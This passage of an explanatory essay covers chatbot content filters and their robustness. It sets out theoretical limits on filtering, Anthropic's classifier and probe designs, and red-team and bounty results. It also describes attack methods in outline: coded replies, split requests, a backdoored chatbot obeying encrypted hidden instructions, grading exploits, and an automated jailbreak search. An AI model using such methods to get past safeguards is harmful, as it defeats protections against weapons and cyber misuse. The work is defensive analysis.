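The same argument works for any allowed text $x$ and any forbidden text $y$, because there is always a reversible code that turns $y$ into $x$. If $P$ is the set of texts the filter allows and $\Sigma^n$ is the set of all texts up to length $n$, it follows that

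$$P=\varnothing\quad\text{or}\quad P=\Sigma^n.$$

The filter must block everything or allow everything.

This conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The chatbot must be able to apply any code that a user describes. The filter must read only the reply, treat every user as someone who might know any code, and never let a coded violation through. In practice, the user has to explain the code to the chatbot, and a filter that also reads the prompt can look for that explanation. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the strict result does not cover such filters, but they add that working out what a complicated set of instructions will do can be as hard as judging a program.

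Many common codes also produce gibberish instead of sentences about a café. An operator can block replies that make no sense, but this will block some legitimate ones too, such as encoded data in a programming task.

Blocking all but a few replies wouldn't solve the problem completely either. If the museum's chatbot could answer only "yes" or "no", a visitor could still learn the year of the whale's arrival in 11 questions, because 11 answers can distinguish $2^{11}$, or 2,048, years. Longer secrets take more questions, so limiting the number of questions helps protect them. At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 questions.

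Glukhov and colleagues also analyse split requests, like the two questions that gave away the year of the whale's arrival. They write the forbidden text as

$$w=S(\{e_1,e_2,\dots,e_n\}),$$

where the $e_i$ are the harmless parts and $S$ is the way they fit together. Splitting can defeat filters that look for particular words as well as those that judge meaning, but the user has to know $S$ already. Someone who asks for the letters of the alphabet one by one can spell out any secret, but only a secret they already know. How much a split request helps an attacker therefore depends on how much of the work is in the parts and how much is in putting them together.

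Glukhov and colleagues conclude that operators should treat content filtering as a security problem and control who can use what, instead of relying on better classifiers alone.

### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that someone could build a chatbot that obeys instructions hidden in ordinary-looking prompts, and that no prompt filter with much less computing power than the chatbot could tell these prompts from innocent ones.

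The construction relies on language models picking each word partly at random. To write a prompt, the attacker runs a language model but replaces its random numbers with an encrypted instruction. Good encryption looks random, so the prompt reads like any other text from that model. The specially built chatbot recovers the numbers from the words, decrypts the instruction and carries it out.

The filter could do the same if it had the key, so the attacker locks the key in a time-lock puzzle, which takes a fixed amount of computing to solve. The key comes from

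$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,\qquad n=pq,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are prime numbers, $r$ is a random number, and "mod $n$" means the remainder after dividing by $n$. Someone who knows only $n$ and $r$ has to square $r$ and take the remainder $t$ times in a row. With $n=33$, $r=2$ and $t=5$, the successive results are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the answer is 4.

Because the attacker chose $p=3$ and $q=11$, they can replace the exponent $2^5=32$ with its remainder after dividing by $(p-1)(q-1)=20$, which is 12, and $2^{12}$ also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. This saves little work here. But if $t$ is a billion and the primes are hundreds of digits long, the attacker needs only a few thousand steps while the chatbot needs a billion, so a filter limited to a million steps can't get the key.

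Ball and colleagues prove related results for stronger filters under different conditions. "Efficient" here means the computing time doesn't grow explosively as the problem gets larger.

| Filter that fails | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| A prompt filter much faster than the chatbot | Time-lock puzzles exist, and someone built the chatbot to solve them and obey the result |
| Any efficient prompt filter | The chatbot shares a secret key with the attacker, or publishes a key for encrypting messages to it, and standard encryption is secure |
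| Any efficient output filter, even one slower than the chatbot | Time-lock puzzles exist, and the harm in a reply is hidden in a puzzle that the filter can't solve |

Cryptographers widely accept the assumptions about puzzles and encryption, but the assumptions about the chatbot are much more restrictive. The theorems show that such a chatbot can exist, not that today's chatbots behave this way. Ball and colleagues call the behaviour of their constructed models contrived. An attacker would have to tell an ordinary chatbot how to decode the prompt, and a filter could look for those instructions. The result matters most to someone who puts a filter around a model that another party trained and may have tampered with.

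Ball and colleagues reply that attackers have exploited seemingly contrived weaknesses before. In 2016, a thief used a flaw that had seemed only theoretical to steal more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain.

They also conclude more broadly that no filter outside a model can make it safe. Their main theorem about prompt filters covers only filters that are much weaker than the chatbot and have no access to its internal workings. They argue that a trustworthy filter as powerful as the chatbot would be pointless, because the operator could replace the chatbot with it. That doesn't quite follow, since a model trained to judge texts may be bad at answering visitors' questions. An operator might accept the cost of running both, as a company does when it uses o3 to check a smaller model.

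These theorems rule out a guarantee against every possible attack, but they don't establish how often a filter fails in practice. A filter that stops 99% of real attacks and one that stops 10% would both be consistent with all of them.

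## How are filters built to withstand attackers?

A developer who expects attackers can make filtering easier by narrowing what the filter has to detect. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the best-documented filters of this kind, screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rather than enforcing a whole content policy. Their main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks in that domain, not every forbidden answer.

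Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain this choice with a simple model. A person without scientific training who attempts a long technical process needs a good answer at every step and can't tell when an answer is wrong. Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. If the attacker gets a full answer for 60% of the steps and half an answer for the rest, an estimate based on the most successful tester, the chance of completing one step is

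$$0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.5=0.77.$$

Filters cut the chance of completing ten steps in a row from about 60% to 7%, and of completing 50 steps from 8% to 0.0002%. Real attackers can ask again when a step fails, so the true benefit is probably much smaller. But a filter that lets some answers through can still be useful against this threat, because the attacker's risk of failure grows with each step.

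### From written rules to training data

The developers begin with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The list includes allowed topics to limit over-blocking. The chemical weapons list had dozens of them, including school chemistry, cosmetics and water purification.

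A language model without refusal training then writes questions for every item on the list and answers them. Software creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by disguising them with known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks from descriptions of known ones. Contractors write harmless questions, which help keep false positives down.

This resembles training a chatbot on a list of known jailbreaks, and it has the same weakness, since a new attack may look like nothing in the data. The advantage is speed, because when testers find a gap, developers can add a rule or a type of disguise and generate thousands of new examples without hiring annotators. Sharma and colleagues found that more data, more kinds of disguise and larger classifiers all raised recall at a fixed false positive rate.

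### The 2025 system

The first version had an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier looked for harmful requests and for attempts to agree on a code with the chatbot. The second task addresses the coded replies Glukhov and colleagues described.

The output classifier worked while the chatbot was writing. After each token, it estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful, and the system stopped the reply once the estimate passed a threshold. A stopped reply stays stopped, so one brief false alarm does as much damage as a long one. To reflect this, the developers gradually changed what they trained:

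$$p_t=(1-\omega)\,s_t+\omega\max_{i\le t}s_i.$$

$s_t$ is the classifier's raw score at token $t$, and $p_t$ is the prediction that training compares with the correct label. The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. If the raw scores for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the prediction at the third token is 0.2 at the start of training and 0.7, the highest of the three scores, at the end. Using the maximum from the start would have made training unstable, because the classifier would learn from only one token at a time.

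Sharma and colleagues checked whether the output classifier stopped replies soon enough. Of 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, 117 had already revealed something harmful when the classifier cut them off.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions.

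However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site. A filter that strict would be unusable, so the result mainly shows that strong protection is possible if the filter also refuses many ordinary requests.

In the most successful reports, participants often exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got the model to write very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected details. One apparent universal jailbreak was a software bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had raised a flag. The classifier had worked correctly, but the user would still have received the text.

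Anthropic then built a cheaper and more lenient version that covered only chemical weapons. It reduced the success rate of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic notes that this increase was not statistically significant. The increase was larger for harmless chemistry questions.

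In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of its classifiers for a week. The 339 participants who got past at least one of the test's eight questions spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four people got past all eight, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. The test was easier for attackers than reality in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to learn that. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas an operator could normally respond to attacks as they appeared.

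### Judging the prompt and reply together

Further testing revealed weaknesses in the two-classifier design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scatter a request in harmless-looking pieces through a long prompt, so the input classifier misses it. Other attacks get the chatbot to disguise its reply, so the output classifier misses the harm. Each classifier's result may be reasonable for the text it receives, because the harm is apparent only when the prompt and reply are read together.

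Their solution was an exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone, then keeps checking the reply together with the prompt as the chatbot writes. If a visitor and a museum's chatbot have agreed that a sentence about the café means "1889", the exchange classifier receives both the agreement and the sentence. The old input classifier could do this without new training, but it was larger than the old output classifier, so using it on replies made the filters 50% more expensive to run.

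Cunningham and colleagues paid attackers to test the designs and counted "high-risk vulnerabilities". These are attacks that get answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. They found 13 in 695,000 queries to the two-classifier system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate per query.

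These rates are based on very few vulnerabilities. If the two designs were equally easy to break and the 15 vulnerabilities fell on queries at random, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of them about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier also protected a different chatbot, although Cunningham and colleagues don't think this mattered much. It is a sensible response to the known attacks, but these counts alone don't show that it is better.

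### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put a smaller exchange classifier in front and sent only what it flagged to the larger one. A flag from the first stage doesn't block anything, so the threshold can be low even if that produces many false positives.

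OpenAI's two-stage moderation is similar, but its first stage picks out sensitive topics, while Anthropic's looks for signs of harmful exchanges, including jailbreaks.

If the small classifier costs $c_1$ per exchange, the large one costs $c_2$, and the first stage passes on a share $e$ of the traffic, then the average cost is

$$c_1+e\,c_2.$$

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of exchanges to it. The average compute per exchange was therefore about $0.33+0.10=0.43$ times what the large classifier would use on everything. With a more efficient large classifier and other improvements, the whole system cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the original exchange classifier.

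Paid attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. None of their attacks got answers to all eight questions. But experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, using substantial effort and automated tools, so a low rate in a bounty does not guarantee that a system will withstand the best attackers.

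### A probe on the model's activations

The small classifier still accounted for 77% of the cost, because it ran on every exchange. To save more, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which reuses activations, the internal representations that the chatbot has already computed. At token $t$, the probe calculates

$$p_t=\sigma(z_t),\qquad z_t=w^{\top}\psi_t+b.$$

$\psi_t$ is a long list of activations from all the model's layers. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight from $w$, then adds up the results and a constant $b$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A total of 0 gives 50%, a total of 4 gives 98%, and a total of −4 gives 2%.

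The calculation takes very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would take about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

One odd word can produce a high score in a harmless text, so training uses the average of the last $M$ totals:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k}.$$

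Averaging scores over a window of about 16 tokens worked best. Suppose 15 tokens each score −4 and one scores 6. The unusual token alone would give a probability of 99.8%, but the average of all 16 is about −3.4, which gives 3%. A longer run of suspicious tokens would still raise the average. In deployment, the filter uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

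The labels cause another difficulty, since each one covers a whole exchange. Imagine two replies that begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one gives dangerous advice. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout that paragraph, because the same words appear once with each label. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by

$$a_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\bar z_j/\tau}},$$

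where $\tau$ controls how unevenly the weights are spread. They used $\tau=1$, so a token with an average of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with an average of −4. The probe can then treat the opening paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, even when the reply later becomes harmful. In a harmless reply, the same weighting heavily penalizes any token at which the probe is confident of harm. That is appropriate, because a single flag can end the reply.

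The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks in a test on about 7,000 exchanges recorded during earlier red-teaming. This was nearly as good as the large classifier, but the probe flagged more harmless science questions. The attacks were all static, so none were adapted to get past the probe.

### Combining the probe and the classifier

In the final system, the probe checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the large classifier. The decision then depends on both:

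$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If a harmless question makes the probe's score slightly too high, a classifier that confidently rates the question harmless can still lower the combined score. The probe and classifier did better together on the recorded attacks than either did alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. The large and small classifiers made more similar mistakes, so combining them helped less.

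Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that activations are also harder for an attacker to manipulate than text. That is plausible, but it needs testing against people trying to fool the probe. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), Google DeepMind has also deployed systems that begin with a probe.

The table compares the four designs. Costs are relative to Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the two-classifier system.

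| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Relative cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and large classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings are the clearest result. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of exchanges. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

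When the designs are measured in the same way, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% for the two-classifier system to 0.05% for the final system. Anthropic reports a larger drop in both of its accounts, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 study, which used a small sample and different classifiers. The final system refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

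Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the previous design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is not evidence that the probe made the system harder to break.

The evidence for the exchange classifier is stronger if the last three designs are counted together. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If the newer designs were no more robust, a difference this large in their favour would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. But this calculation treats queries as independent and equally skilled, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions partway through the series.

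### What a disguise costs the attacker

An attacker has to get past the filters and still get a useful answer. A complicated disguise can make the chatbot's answers worse, because the model has to decode the request, work out a scientifically correct answer and disguise its reply.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the reply affected the accuracy of Claude Opus 4's answers. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of hard but harmless science questions with four possible answers each. The model normally got 74.2% right, but it got only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. An attacker who used the second disguise would get past the filter but receive mostly wrong answers, without knowing which ones were wrong.

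This loss, often called the jailbreak tax, is shrinking. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. They measured how much of its normal accuracy each model lost:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{\text{normal accuracy}-\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{normal accuracy}}.$$

By this measure, Opus 4 lost 34% and 56% under the two attacks. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when given the most time to think. One reason is that stronger models are better at decoding, so a cipher that severely impairs a weak model may only slightly impair a strong one.

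The loss also depends on the type of task. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on biology questions that mostly test recall. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40% for a version of Opus 4.6. Disguises may therefore still interfere with complicated work.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks would not have got past Anthropic's current filters, so the average loss of accuracy doesn't show how much a successful attacker would lose. Some elaborate ciphers got 52% to 92% of harmful requests through but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The strongest attack got 92% to 100% through and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers arguing that a model is safe not to rely on jailbreaks making its answers worse.

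### An automated attack from outside

That strongest attack came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested the safeguards of leading AI companies for two years and broken them on every model it tried. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes the attack as fully automated and needing to know only whether the filter blocked each attempt. The attack produced universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-5.

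The attack on Anthropic's system took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330. It raised the share of expected technical details in answers to a set of harmful biology questions from zero to an average of 25.5%, or 68% with better prompting. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its standard for a universal jailbreak.

In the earlier bounty, people made only 198,000 attempts against the final system, fewer than the number of automated queries. A design that looks strong after 1,700 hours of human effort may not have been tested against as much searching as a computer can do for a few hundred dollars.

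The low price doesn't include the expertise the attack requires, however. UK AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers. The attack also sets off the filter many times before it succeeds. AISI notes that an ordinary OpenAI account would probably have been banned for this, but the accounts used in the test were exempt.

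AISI therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because improving a classifier that judges one exchange at a time may not be enough. Both companies have since added defences against this attack.

Anthropic has also added a check in which Claude, after each reply, briefly assesses the conversation and rates how urgently a person should review it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that this check caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, with a false positive rate of 1%. That false positive rate, 20 times the final filter's refusal rate, would be too high for blocking replies but may be acceptable for choosing what to examine further. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so it doesn't show how much misuse both miss. Zhang and colleagues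 say the check has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

### Which harms the method covers

Anthropic also uses classifiers against cyberattacks, where harmful and legitimate requests are harder to tell apart. In June 2026, Amazon researchers bypassed the classifiers protecting Claude Fable 5, even though Anthropic had given that model an unusually large safety margin by blocking many requests that were probably harmless. The technique exposed software flaws that several weaker models could also find. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a retrained classifier now blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. FAR.AI's tests, which used fixed attacks, found no universal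 jailbreak for Fable 5.

None of these tests covers vague categories such as toxicity. The constitution for chemical weapons lists specific activities and officially listed chemicals, so a language model can write examples that clearly fall on one side or the other. With a rule against "disrespectful" replies, the examples would depend much more on what the model treats as disrespectful, and the classifier would learn the same standard. Exchange classifiers and probes might still help, but developers would have to test them on examples that people often label differently.

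The measures of success would also have to change, because a single insult can do all the harm an attacker wanted, while one incomplete answer about weapons may be of little use. Disguising a request in a complicated way can make the model's answers worse, but this would matter little to an attacker who wants an insult, since a model that gets most science questions wrong can still write one.

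## Should the two be combined or kept separate in a deployed system?

One guard model can judge both whether a text breaks the policy and whether someone is attacking the system. The operator should still keep the two verdicts apart, because they call for different thresholds and different responses. There are three main ways to arrange the checks:

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main drawback |
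|---|---|---|
| One guard model for content and attacks | The system makes one call instead of two | A text that confuses the model may get past both checks |
| Separate detectors for content and for attacks | Each can have its own data, thresholds and staff | There is more to run, and false alarms come from two places |
| A content check that ignores how the user got the output | New jailbreaks don't make it out of date | It misses coded replies and hijacked actions |

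The simplest option is to check only the content of the output. This treats an insult the same whether it came from an innocent pirate joke or a jailbreak. But it would miss a quiz answer written in an agreed code, and it would pass the polite email that sent a teacher's booking to a stranger. It also leaves no record of failed attacks, which the museum would need to notice a visitor who keeps trying.

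### One model for both

*AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, December 2025), a paper from the software company ServiceNow, argues that the two should be combined because separate detectors make a system slower and more complicated. It describes an 8-billion-parameter guard model of the same name, which gives two labels in one answer, safe or unsafe and adversarial or not. In a conversation, the first label applies to the chatbot's last reply and the second to the user's last message.

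The training examples cover all four combinations of the labels, including safe attacks, such as a message that tries to override the chatbot's instructions just to make it say hello. Only about 21,000 of the 328,000 examples (6%) were safe attacks, but without them the model could have learned to treat "attack" and "unsafe" as the same thing.

Kasundra and colleagues tested the model on about 45,000 items from public content benchmarks and 18,000 from public attack benchmarks. These are some of the results:

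| Model | F1 on content | Safe items flagged | F1 on attacks | Non-attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | 0.88 | 11% | 0.93 | 11% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.87 | 15% | 0.87 | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose mode | 0.89 | 9% | 0.50 | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.77 | 6% | 0.63 | 6% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.04 | 2% | 0.83 | 17% |

AprielGuard, which does both jobs, nearly matched the best content guard at detecting harmful content and beat every other model in the comparison at detecting attacks, including Llama Prompt Guard 2, which only detects attacks. So a combined model doesn't have to be worse at either job. But the comparison can't show that combining the jobs helped, because the models also differ in size and training data.

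Some of the attacks that the content guards missed may also have been correct decisions about content. Qwen3Guard had an F1 of only 0.01 on two sets of conversations, but a guard that judges the reply should not flag an attack that the chatbot refused.

Blocking everything that either AprielGuard label flags would block between 11% and 22% of harmless items like those in the benchmarks. Ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms, but an operator might still prefer to block only what the content label flags and log what the attack label flags.

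How much computation a joint model saves depends on which models it replaces. Llama Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters, about 1% as many as AprielGuard, so running it alongside a content guard adds little computation. But it can process only 512 tokens at a time, so the system has to split longer texts into pieces.

Kasundra and colleagues also built their own test of assistants that use tools. AprielGuard's F1 was 0.86 on content and 0.95 on attacks, while Qwen3Guard's best scores were 0.40 and 0.22. Of the unsafe items, 94% were also attacks, so a model that detected attacks perfectly and called them all unsafe would have scored about 0.84 on content without judging the content. But it would also have flagged 42% of the safe items, while AprielGuard flagged only 2%. This is good evidence that one model can judge content and attacks separately.

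The test is weaker evidence that AprielGuard far outperforms its rivals, because AprielGuard's developers wrote it around their own list of attacks. All of these were static, and the paper leaves robustness to adaptive attacks for future work.

### Reasons to keep them apart

Mistakes about content and mistakes about attacks have different consequences. If the museum's filter wrongly flags a reply, a visitor loses an answer. If a detector wrongly reports an attack, the visitor may lose nothing if the museum only logs the report, but may lose their account if the museum bans attackers automatically. With a single combined score, the museum would have to use one threshold for both kinds of mistake. This is a reason to keep the verdicts separate, but one model can still produce both, as AprielGuard does with its two labels.

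The two jobs also need updates at different times. A new jailbreak may need a fix within days, while a rule against insults can stay the same for years. Retraining a shared model to catch the jailbreak might change its decisions about insults, so the operator would have to retest it on both jobs.

Anthropic instead divides its safeguards for Claude Fable 5 by subject. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists checks for four subjects: offensive cybersecurity, biology, attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers, and some work on building advanced language models. The cybersecurity and biology classifiers each have to catch both plain requests and jailbreaks, so each combines content moderation and adversarial robustness within its subject. This division let Anthropic retrain the cybersecurity classifier in June 2026 and the biology classifier later that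 summer.

Dividing the work by subject also makes it easier to use the right experts. Anthropic consulted specialists inside and outside the company to revise the biology rules. Someone who can tell vaccine research from weapons work may not be especially good at judging whether a joke is hateful, and neither skill helps much with recognizing new ways of disguising harmful content.

Privacy is the strongest reason to keep the two separate, because they need to store data for different lengths of time and a better classifier can't change that. A content filter can check a reply and discard it immediately. But Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so detecting it requires keeping data long enough to compare them. Monitoring can also reveal stolen customer logins. Anthropic therefore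 began keeping customers' data for 30 days with Fable 5.

Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise that lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems still look for patterns across sessions, but they can send warnings straight to the customer without review by Anthropic's staff. This should work well when an outsider has stolen an account, but it depends more on trust when the customer's own employees are responsible for the misuse. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that OpenAI had announced a system for monitoring without retention a month earlier.

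### When an attack beats both layers

Most deployed systems have at least two layers, a model trained to refuse and a filter around it. An attack has to beat both:

$$P(\text{pass})=P(\text{beats model})\times P(\text{beats filter}\mid\text{beats model}).$$

The vertical bar means "given that". If the model stops 90% of attacks and the filter stops 90% of the rest, $0.1\times0.1$, or 1%, get through. But the attacks that reach the filter were good enough to beat the model, so they are not a random sample. If the filter stops only about 50% of them, $0.1\times0.5$, or 5%, get through. If attempts were independent, an attacker would then need an average of 20 attempts to get one through, instead of 100.

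Testing the layers separately can hide this. Suppose evaluators send the same 1,000 attacks to the model and to an input filter:

| | Filter stops | Filter misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Model complies | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The model and the filter each stop 90% of the 1,000 attacks, so multiplying their miss rates would predict that ten get through, but 50 do. The evaluators would find this out only by testing the filter on attacks that had already beaten the model, or by testing the whole system.

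Layers are more likely to fail together when they share training data or a base model. Two labels from one guard model share both, so a disguise that hides the attack may hide the forbidden content too. AprielGuard's overall scores don't show how often that happens. A separate detector may have the same weakness, since its developers may have trained it on the same published jailbreaks. Xin and colleagues found that even a prompt check and a reply check had failures in common when the same filter did both.

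Extra layers also add false alarms. If the model refuses 2% of harmless requests and the filter blocks 2% of the rest, almost 4% of harmless requests go unanswered.

### Different thresholds for different harms

How many of these false alarms are worth accepting depends on the harm. Suppose a score $p$ is a reliable estimate of the probability that a text is a violation, and let $\lambda$ again be the number of false alarms that one miss is worth. Blocking the text is worthwhile if $\lambda p$ is greater than $1-p$, which means

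$$p>\frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

If the museum considers a mild insult about as bad as a lost answer, $\lambda$ is 1 and it should block replies that score above 50%. If helping someone build a weapon is as bad as 9,999 lost answers, the threshold is 0.01%. These values are only illustrations, but one threshold can't serve both purposes, because a 50% threshold would release a reply that had a 49% chance of helping with a weapon and a 0.01% threshold would block nearly every joke.

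Anthropic came close to this extreme when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic, 2026). In August it rewrote the rules behind the classifier and retrained the classifier, which reduced blocked biology requests by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 now usually answers questions about lab results or symptoms, but not those about virology, toxicology or molecular design.

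Training a better classifier, unlike just raising the threshold, can reduce false alarms without missing many more dangerous requests. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful requests but doesn't give a recall figure.

The right threshold also depends on how capable the model is, since a weaker model is less useful for a dangerous project. Anthropic blocks only a narrow set of higher-risk requests for Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

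The costs vary even within one subject. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
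| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow |

"Dual use" means that the same work can help an attacker or a defender, and often no one can tell which from the request alone. Anthropic accepts that some of the techniques it prohibits have honest uses, but judges that attackers gain far more from them.

### How Fable 5 came to be withdrawn

These choices led to a dispute with the US government in June 2026. In April, Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected defenders and providers of critical software. On June 9, it released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted partners, while Fable 5, which had Anthropic's strongest safeguards to date, was open to anyone.

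Amazon researchers soon found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic reports that the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

After the government learned of Amazon's report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on June 12 imposing export controls on both models. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access, wherever that person lived. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

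Over the next two and a half weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on the retrained classifier, which blocks that one technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in routine coding and debugging.

The Commerce Department first let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick had found appropriate safeguards in place. On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

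### The government's reasons

The government has only partly explained the order. According to News Times, Lutnick did not say in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. He cited laws that allow controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Just Security noted that the government had not published the order or its reasons.

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes an unnamed senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said it had not taken requests for a fix seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic denied this, saying that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Another person close to the company told the Miami Herald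 that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

In July, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told a congressional committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for assessing models. According to Anthropic, the centre considered even the original safeguards extremely strong.

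Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models when he lifted the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means a product reaches people who aren't supposed to have it. His wording suggests that the new safeguards mattered, but it doesn't show how dangerous the government thought the bypass was.

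### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 relies on the model's unusually large safety margin. The classifiers block any request that doesn't look clearly safe, including many that are probably harmless.

A margin helps against jailbreaks because a disguise may lower a request's score by only a limited amount. Suppose harmful requests score at least 0.8, and a certain disguise lowers any score by 0.3. A disguised harmful request could then score 0.5, so a filter with a threshold of 0.7 would let it through, but one with a threshold of 0.4 would block it.

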